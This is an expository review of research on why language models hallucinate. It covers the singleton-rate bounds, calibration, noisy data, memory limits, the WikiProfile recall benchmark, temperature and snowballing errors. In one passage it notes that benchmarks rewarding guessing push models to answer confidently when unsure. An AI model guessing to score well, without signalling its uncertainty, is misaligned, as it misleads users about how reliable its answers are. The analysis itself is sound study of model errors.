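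Hiding one of the ten mentions at random shows why the estimate works. If the hidden mention is of Einstein or Curie, the same person still appears among the other nine. The dentist, the mayor and the violinist are each mentioned only once, so the hidden mention has a 30% chance of naming someone who doesn't appear in the rest. The next mention from the same sources should have about the same chance of naming someone new.

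Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. A guarantee that Kalai and colleagues derive implies that, with 99% confidence, an estimate based on 10,000 mentions is within about 6 percentage points of the true missing mass. With 100 million mentions, it is within 0.06 points.

The singleton rate matters because it indicates how often a model will be asked for a birthday that the corpus never mentions. The model doesn't have to get the singletons themselves wrong, since it could memorise the dentist's birthday from its one mention.

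### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected the missing mass to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one *arbitrary fact*, meaning a fact that one cannot infer from patterns in other data. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a model that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write false ones.

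The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, so that a fifth of the facts in new documents would be absent from the training data.
2. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model also gives about 20% of its probability to claims that are absent from the training data.
3. Nothing in the training data indicates which of those claims are true.
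4. False claims vastly outnumber true ones, because Wilkins ate one lunch on Tuesday and could have eaten thousands of others. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false claims.

For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala prove that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

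where $n$ is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when there are enough false claims for every true one, and the last shrinks as the corpus grows.

Calibration here concerns the meaning of a statement rather than its individual tokens. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are well calibrated word by word but seldom produce plausible falsehoods, because they mostly produce gibberish.

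The error rate this result implies depends heavily on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala give a hypothetical in which half of all posts about everyday events, such as lunches, contain a fact found nowhere else. About half of a calibrated model's statements about such events would then be false. But the title of a research article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV, the university's website and various indexes, so few titles would be missing from a large corpus. The theorem therefore gives no reason for a model to invent references, although chatbots have been notorious for it. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

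### Generating text and judging it

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of error, to models that answer questions, and to training text in which people sometimes say "I don't know". They did this by relating the task of writing valid text to that of judging whether a text is valid.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible texts that are valid and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half the items in the judging test come from the training text, which by assumption is all valid. The other half come from $\mathcal{E}$, with every member equally likely. A language model can take this test without further training if we accept each text to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and reject the rest. Then

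$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a text from $\mathcal{E}$, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

Valid and false items each carry half of the test's weight, so twice the test's error rate equals the share of valid items that the model rejects plus the share of false items that it accepts.

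- **Accepted false texts.** Each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they have more probability than their share of $\mathcal{E}$. The model therefore generates them at least that often.
- **Rejected valid texts.** The share of training text that the model rejects differs by $\delta$ from the probability that it generates a text below the threshold. Texts below the threshold are either false, and count towards err, or valid. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, since none has more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

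Adding the two gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| + \delta$, which is the theorem.

A stranger's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the valid items in the test and none of the false ones, and its error rate is ½. The theorem then gives $\text{err} \ge 1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. This bound is almost exact, because a date sampled from the model is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.726% of the time.

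Suppose the training text always gives a date, but the model always answers "I don't know". The model never makes a false statement, so any correct theorem must allow an error rate of zero. This one does, because the model is as badly calibrated as possible, with $\delta = 1$.

### Why training makes δ small

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of texts that the model accepts. The miscalibration term is

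$$\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

where $\hat p(\mathcal{A})$ is the probability that the model generates a text in this set, and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is the probability that a text from the training distribution is in it. Anyone with access to both can estimate $\delta$ by sampling. If 60% of the model's own texts are above the threshold and 70% of training texts are, $\delta$ is 0.1.

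In this example the model has given too little probability to the texts in $\mathcal{A}$. To correct this, multiply the probability of each of them by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} - p(\mathcal{A})\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(\mathcal{A}) + s\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$. The size of that slope is exactly $\delta$. With the figures above, the slope is −0.1, so a slightly larger $s$ reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at an $s$ of about 1.56, where the model also gives these texts 70%. As long as $\delta$ is not zero, training can still reduce the loss, provided the network is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

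A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement because $\delta$ compares the model with the text at only one threshold. This makes the theorem stronger, since it applies to any model that meets the requirement.

Tests of real models make a small $\delta$ plausible for base models, although they did not measure $\delta$ itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions and grouped answers by meaning. Base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could reasoning before the answer, which made base models underconfident.

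### The bound for arbitrary facts

To obtain a number from the general theorem, Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers are random and unrelated to one another, like strangers' birthdays. Each question has one right answer and at least $W$ wrong ones. The training data contain $N$ examples, and sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

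$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{W}$$

The proof's main idea is that the right answer to an unseen question cannot have influenced the model, so we may imagine choosing it at random after training. Suppose the model accepts $k$ of the 365 possible dates for a stranger. It rejects the true date with probability $1 - k/365$ and accepts a random wrong one with probability $k/365$. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so on average the model misjudges half the test items for that person, whichever dates it accepts.

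For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2, $W$ is 364, so the last term is about 0.005. The bound then depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples ($N$) | $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | Below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.71, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples if $\delta$ is zero. With 100 million, a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong, even though every training example is correct. The examples are statements of birthdays rather than tokens, so only a very large corpus would contain 100 million of them.

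The lower bound is nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.2, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. A base model that gets many more birthdays wrong must have another problem, such as noisy data, poor memory or poor recall.

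These percentages apply if people ask about each birthday as often as it appears in the corpus. Users who ask mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors, and those who ask about their neighbours would see more.

### Adding false statements to the calculation

All of this assumes noiseless training data. Kalai and colleagues do not analyze noise formally, because they consider it obvious that bad data affect pretraining much as they affect classification.

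A rough calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, can fill the gap. Suppose the missing mass is 20% and 3% of the statements in the corpus are false, a figure close to the estimated rate of contradicted facts in Wikipedia. A calibrated model gets nearly all of the unseen 20% wrong. For the other 80%, it repeats the false statements as often as they occur, or 3% of the time:

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.03 = 0.224$$

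The total error rate is 22.4%, of which noise contributes 2.4 percentage points. The attributable share is 2.4/22.4, or about 11%.

This figure depends on several assumptions. The model samples its answers at a temperature of 1, never abstains, and makes no other kinds of mistakes. The errors are spread evenly over the facts the corpus mentions. Cleaning replaces each false statement with a true one and adds no new facts, so the missing mass stays the same.

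The missing mass has a very large effect on the result. If it is $m$ and the false share of statements is $q$, noise accounts for $(1-m)q\,/\,(m + (1-m)q)$ of the errors:

| Missing mass | Total error rate with 3% false | Share due to noise, 1% false | 3% false | 10% false |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 51.5% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 16% | 36% | 66% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
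| 0% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a corpus mentions facts often, such as the capitals of countries, it leaves out little that the model needs to answer questions about them. The model therefore makes few errors on these questions, and noise can explain most of them. Noise explains only a few of the many errors that the model makes about obscure facts. The percentage of all hallucinations that noise explains therefore depends on the mix of common and obscure facts in the test questions.

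If the model uses greedy decoding, it also matters how the errors are spread across facts. Suppose every known fact has three mentions, each with an independent 3% chance of giving the same wrong answer. Most of the mentions are wrong for only 0.26% of these facts, and the share of errors due to noise drops from 11% to about 1%. Suppose instead that the false statements are concentrated on a few misconceptions and make up just over half of the mentions of each affected fact. Greedy decoding then gets nearly 6% of the known facts wrong, weighted by how often the corpus mentions them, and noise accounts for almost a fifth of all errors.

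### Experiments with varying numbers of rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between rare facts and hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were true entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled how many entries appeared only once, trained each model on 10,000 samples, and had it generate 10,000 new entries.

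As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false entries rose from about 0% to about 50%. A bigram model can produce a false entry from true ones by joining an actor and film from one entry to a director from another. The share of false entries rose only about half as much as the singleton rate, but this is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

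They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and generated fewer false biographies. None of the training data contained false statements, so noise cannot explain the differences.

Repeating some of the examples reduced hallucination further. For the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The share of false statements in freely generated biographies fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when given a name and asked for a particular detail stayed near its level before the repetition. Without the repetition, this accuracy continued to improve slowly while the hallucination rate stayed high.

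Repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and assigns less probability to uncertain claims. Its output therefore contains fewer falsehoods. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. The benefit matters less to someone who asks about a particular obscure person, since the model cannot answer by talking about somebody else.

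Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Early repetition lowered the GPT-2 models' rates by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both stages helped none of the four models. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence of what repetition would do for a modern chatbot. The link between rare facts and hallucination is better supported, because it appeared in every type of model tested.

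### Confident errors about unfamiliar people

The mathematical results concern what a model has learned by the end of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning during training. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six details such as a birthplace and a university. For each person, they set aside some sentence patterns for testing, so that a model could not succeed just by memorising a sentence.

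The models learned in three phases. First they learned how common each answer was overall, such as which universities had the most graduates. Their performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. During the plateau, the models formed the attention patterns that later let them connect a name to its details. They learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

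At the end of the first phase, the models gave each university a probability close to its overall frequency, regardless of the person. They were well calibrated, but a university sampled from these probabilities would usually be wrong. Once the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data, assigning a high probability to a wrong university. Zucchet and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for these overconfident answers. Under the broader definition, a wrong answer sampled during the plateau is also a hallucination.

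This complicates the theory, because it shows that a model can be calibrated on its training data and badly calibrated on new people. The loss may do little to prevent this when the same people keep recurring, since the model rarely has to predict anything about someone new. Real pretraining introduces new people throughout, so the loss should penalize this miscalibration more. The models were still less confident about new people than about familiar ones, so their probabilities were of some use in judging which answers to trust.

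Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned a trained model on a new group of people. Its performance on the original group fell sharply within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers attribute the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores its associations. The singleton rate does not account for these errors, because the training data stated the facts correctly many times.

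### Guesses that turn out to be right

Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but many facts are partly predictable. A name can suggest a nationality, and a chemist can often say which unknown compounds are likely to exist.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a "frontier" of claims that the data make plausible but don't settle. If half of these claims are true, a model that generates them produces one discovery for each hallucination.

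To test this, the researchers trained two open models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They varied the singleton rate, the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. As the singleton rate rose, the models correctly predicted more materials that were added to the database after the training data's cutoff date. On held-out materials from the same period as the training data, both correct discoveries and hallucinations increased. Training for three or five passes through the data instead of one made the models less well calibrated, and discoveries no longer increased with the singleton rate.

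These tests count combinations of elements rather than individual facts, so they don't directly measure the missing mass, but they do show that a model can answer some of it correctly. If the model in the combined estimate guesses correctly on 30% of unseen facts, missing facts cause errors on 14% of questions instead of 20%, the total error rate falls to 16.4%, and the share of errors due to noise rises from 11% to about 15%. A good enough model can work out facts that follow fully from rules, such as the result of an addition, even if the training data never mentions the particular answer.

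### Models that are not calibrated

The bounds subtract miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model could in principle avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". They consider hallucination inevitable only for well-calibrated base models. In a 2025 talk on this work, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate it. In practice, tests that reward guessing give developers an incentive to train models that guess when they are unsure.

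Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate whether a model hallucinates from how often it does. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate. They prove that a model that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones.

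The hallucination rate is then close to the innovation rate, at least when true statements are rare and arbitrary. If a model puts 5% of its probability on unseen statements, nearly all of that 5% falls on false ones. This applies to overconfident models as well as calibrated ones, and more data does not help unless the innovation rate also falls.

Their results are much less informative when stated in terms of the missing mass. One of their bounds needs fewer assumptions than Kalai and Vempala's comparable bound, but it divides the missing mass by $K + 1$, where $K$ is the largest possible number of true facts. With a missing mass of 20% and a million facts, it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least 0.00002%. Their work therefore strengthens the claim that hallucination occurs but does not support a rate of 20%.

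This framework also defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training data, so noise such as a popular misconception would count as fact. In a small test on customer reviews, Das and Srivastava found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together. However, they defined hallucination as text that did not read like a possible review, so the test provides little evidence about false statements.

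### Errors from limited memory

The missing mass explains errors about facts that a corpus omits. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model can also make errors when the corpus omits nothing. They assume perfect data and a closed world, in which the training data contain every true fact and any other claim counts as false. The model only has to judge whether a claim is one of those facts, but it has limited memory for storing them.

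One might expect a model that runs out of memory to forget some facts or become unsure of them. Guo and Li prove that, for a model that minimises cross-entropy loss, the best use of limited memory is different. It gives all the true facts the same high confidence, gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and gives the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the true facts. If $q$ is the share of false claims in this last group, the memory needed for each fact is

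$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

With 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in a thousand looks just like a true one. With 20 bits, it is about one in a million. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also rejecting every fact. Storing a rough description that fits every fact is a form of compression. It takes less space than storing the facts exactly, but some false claims fit the description too.

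The theorem describes an ideal limit in which true facts are very rare among possible claims. To see how closely real networks approach this limit, the researchers trained small ones to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some other strings the same high confidence. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 book numbers or 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. The model used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

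Real facts often have structure that makes them easier to store. If a model has a list of people and each has one birthday, it can record each date exactly in about 8.5 bits, with no false matches. The theorem covers random sets of claims and does not account for such rules. It also does not show how much memory a large model devotes to birthdays, which depends on its training as well as its size.

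Limited memory is another reason that the singleton rate may underestimate the errors that clean data would leave. If limited memory caused wrong answers to a further 10% of all questions in the combined estimate, the total error rate would be 32.4% and the share of errors due to noise would fall from 11% to about 7%.

### How many facts appear only once?

The singleton rate of 20% is an illustration. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate for the facts in a large pretraining corpus. The figure of one half for everyday events is also a guess.

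Counting repeated sentences is relatively easy. *Are most sentences unique?* (2025) looked for exact duplicates in eight collections of text. Duplicates made up 0.8% of the sentences in US presidents' inaugural addresses and 12.5% in the British National Corpus, which has about six million sentences. The highest figure was 55.8%, for transcripts of adults talking with young children. Most written sentences are therefore unique, but this does not mean that most facts are, because two articles can give the same birthday in different words and many sentences contain no arbitrary fact.

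*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) comes closer by counting facts. For each fact on an existing list, it searches a training corpus for sentences that contain both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. The count is approximate, since a sentence can mention both names without stating the fact. The list is a bigger problem for estimating the singleton rate, because it contains only facts that somebody has already recorded elsewhere, while many singletons are probably in obituaries, minutes of local meetings and other places that nobody has catalogued.

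Measuring the singleton rate would also require deciding whether to count copies. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact with several mentions into a singleton. The lower count better reflects the number of independent sources if the removed pages all copied one source, but it makes the corpus look less complete than it was if those pages were independent.

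Noise can also distort the count. If a thousand pages give Einstein's birthday and one misprints it, a program that counts distinct statements will treat the misprint as a rare fact because it appears only once. If 3% of statements are false and every error is different, misprints alone could add three percentage points to the singleton rate. The 2025 version of the theorem instead counts people whose birthday is mentioned only once. This avoids the problem for Einstein, but a wrong date in the dentist's only mention would still count as a singleton.

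## Separating missing knowledge from failed recall and decoding

The singleton rate helps to estimate how many facts a model never had a chance to learn, but a model can also give a wrong answer about a fact that it has stored. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask about the same fact in several ways. Suppose a model gives the wrong name for a band's bassist. Each possible explanation predicts a different pattern when they ask again:

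| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong even after reading the source article up to the name, often with varying guesses |
| It learned a false answer | The same wrong name every time, even after reading the article |
| It stored the fact but failed to retrieve it | Right after reading the article up to the name, wrong when asked a plain question |
| Sampling picked a less probable answer | Right with greedy decoding, wrong in some samples |

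These patterns overlap. A model that never learned the bassist's name may guess the same common name every time, which looks like a learned falsehood. Researchers would have to search the training data to find out whether any page gives that name for the bassist.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish missing facts from failed recall. One of its 2,150 facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. WikiProfile has ten questions about it:

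- **Two questions with context.** In one, the model receives the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
- **Four questions without context.** Two ask who the bassist was, once in wording close to the article's and once in conversational English. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band.
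- **Four multiple-choice questions.** These repeat the four questions without context but add a list of possible answers. The wrong options for the bassist include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, the band's guitarist and drummer.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question is

$$g = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

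which leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with context. It counts as *known* only if the model scores above 0.5 on all four open questions without context. If a model named Paterson in six of eight answers after reading the article's text, but named the band in only three of eight answers to a conversational question, the fact would be encoded but not known.

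Some models can write out intermediate text before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues call *thinking*. They switched it off for the questions with context, so that a model could not work out an answer it had not stored. They asked the other questions both with and without it. The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
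|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall about 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and for GPT-5 this share was about 34%. Larger Gemma 3 models stored far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts they stored and could not recall was also larger.

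In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. If it mainly helped the model work out answers from other facts, it should have recovered more of the facts that the model had not encoded.

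The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model passes the storage test with one success out of two but needs four out of four to pass the recall test. Suppose it had an independent 85% chance of passing each question, with or without context. It would then count as encoding $1 - 0.15^2$, or 98%, of the facts but as knowing only $0.85^4$, or 52%. Results for questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5 still failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so a gap does seem to exist, but its size depends on the definitions.

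### Why a model fails to recall a stored fact

Rare facts are much harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

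Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail when asked what B is, a problem known as the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the question reversed it. Rewording a question without reversing it had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests.

With multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the association in both directions and had trouble only with recall. But when "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can use the association from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned. The results therefore do not rule out that the reverse association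 is missing.

Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20 points) than with popular ones (11 points). *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two mechanisms by which thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning.

One way thinking improves factual accuracy is by giving the model extra computation. Researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Although the repeated sentence contained no information, accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and from 45.7% to 55.4%. Very long repetitions helped less.

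Thinking also helps because the model recalls related facts, which make the correct answer more probable. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model gave the wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the answer, but not when they supplied meaningless text of similar length.

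*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and other factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that models do not necessarily make the best use of thinking by default.

### What failed recall implies about noisy data

The WikiProfile results suggest that noisy training data explains only a small share of models' factual failures. Even with thinking, GPT-5 failed on about 16% of the facts, but only 4% were facts it had not encoded. If false pages did harm only by preventing a model from storing the truth, they could explain at most a quarter of these failures and about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Both limits overstate the effect of noise, because the unencoded facts include those the model never learned at all.

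But false pages in the training data can also interfere with recall. A model may store both the true answer and a popular false one, complete the Wikipedia passage correctly because the wording is familiar, and still give the false answer when asked directly. This would count as a recall failure under WikiProfile, even though deleting the false pages might fix it.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, show that models store competing answers. They searched for pairs of web pages that disagreed about a fact, using pages that a standard quality filter would discard. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent, authoritative sources supported both answers, and told 32 models to give every answer they could recall. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52% of the questions, gave only one to 45%, and failed on 2%.

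For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Eighteen models gave both dates, usually with the explanation that she was baptized on the 27th. Twenty-five models gave either 1975 or 1978 as the year Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints, and none gave both.

Models were more likely to include the less common answer when more pages supported it. When more pages supported the common answer, models failed less often but more often gave only one answer. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public corpus instead. Their results are therefore correlations, not measured effects of the training data. Still, they suggest that a model that gives a popular false answer may also have stored the true one.

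Accurate text can interfere with recall in a similar way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests this with pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, the researchers wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from four companies had to choose the right person. When given only the description and the candidates' names, the models had error rates ranging from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions. In many cases, a model chose the wrong scientist even though it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

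The paper illustrates the mechanism with a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may choose Einstein because his name appears so often with special relativity. The paper also offers a proof that the model favors the candidate with the more frequent association, but the proof assumes that the description does not change the relative probabilities of the two candidates. This nearly assumes the result, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

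The recall figures also apply only to well-documented facts, because WikiProfile draws on Wikipedia. Pan and colleagues used questions that began with obscure web pages, but each answer needed support from an authoritative source, so these facts are not especially obscure either.

### How temperature changes the answer

The wrong answer may also come from decoding. A low temperature favours the most probable answer, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suppose that each city name is a single token and that one model, when asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 50%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 20%. A second model gives Sydney 50%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 20%.

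| Temperature | Top answer | Second | Third | Errors if Canberra is top | Errors if Canberra is second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 34.2% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 58.5% | 67.8% |

Lowering the temperature helps the first model and hurts the second. Researchers can find out how much sampling contributes to a model's errors by asking each question once with greedy decoding and several times at the usual temperature.

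Sampled and greedy answers have to be compared question by question. Suppose a model has the first pattern on 600 questions and the second on 400. At a temperature of 1, it gets about 580 questions wrong. Greedy decoding corrects 300 of these errors but gets 120 questions wrong that sampling had got right, leaving 400 errors. The total falls by only 180, although sampling caused 300 of the original errors.

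An error that disappears with greedy decoding can still come from noisy data, such as a wrong year that a minority of pages repeat. Either greedy decoding or cleaning the data would fix that error. Errors that remain with greedy decoding could come from a false claim that most pages repeat, a fact the model never learned, or a fact it learned but failed to recall.

### Measurements of temperature and accuracy

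Pan and colleagues ran four open models on all 1,094 of their questions at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding) and 1. They counted a response as a failure if it included a wrong answer or omitted both accepted ones.

| Model | Failures at temperature 1 | Failures at temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29.5% | 30.4% |

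For these models and questions, turning off randomness with greedy decoding therefore removed at most about 6% of a model's failures, and for Gemma it added some. These are net changes, so sampling may have affected more individual answers than the totals show.

Higher temperatures look much more harmful in Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. For each of five models and three sets of questions, the researchers selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, asking each question ten times at every setting. Accuracy fell for every model, and by more than 60% for some of the smaller ones.

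Fastowski and colleagues left out every question that a model got wrong at a temperature of 0, so the only change their results could show from sampling was a right answer becoming wrong. The same is true of the table's results for the model that ranks Canberra first. They contrast their findings with earlier work by Renze and Guven, who found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy.

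Temperature can also affect different kinds of error differently. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about documents supplied with the prompt. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but higher temperatures made most models less likely to invent information missing from the documents, possibly because "the document does not say" was often the second most probable answer, which decoding at temperature 0 never chooses. The study tested reading rather than recall, so its results may not apply to facts stored in the weights.

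A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot correct what a model has learned. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for not using temperature to reduce hallucination in industrial systems.

### How one wrong word leads to more

Each word a model generates changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Suppose a model is naming a bassist and gives the correct name, "Bobby Paterson", a probability of 40% and two wrong names, both beginning with "James", 30% each. Greedy decoding chooses "James" as the first word because its total probability is 60%, even though "Bobby Paterson" is the most probable full name. The model can then no longer complete the right name, and if it goes on to describe the bassist's career, it will probably describe the career of the wrong man.

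This is called *snowballing*, and greedy decoding does not prevent it. Lamba and colleagues give the example of a biography that calls a lawyer a doctor.

Snowballing complicates any count of false statements. Freeman and colleagues warn that errors in a model's output are not independent, since one early misunderstanding can make later statements that depend on it false too. One false page could lead to ten false statements, of which only the first matches anything in the training data. The share of false statements traced to the training data would then be 10%, although deleting the page might remove all ten errors.

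Gekhman and colleagues measured something similar in text that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while thinking. They collected 100 attempts at each question and used a model with web search to check the facts in each attempt. The final answer was right less often when at least one of those facts was false:

| Set of questions | All checked facts true | At least one false |
|---|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
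| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

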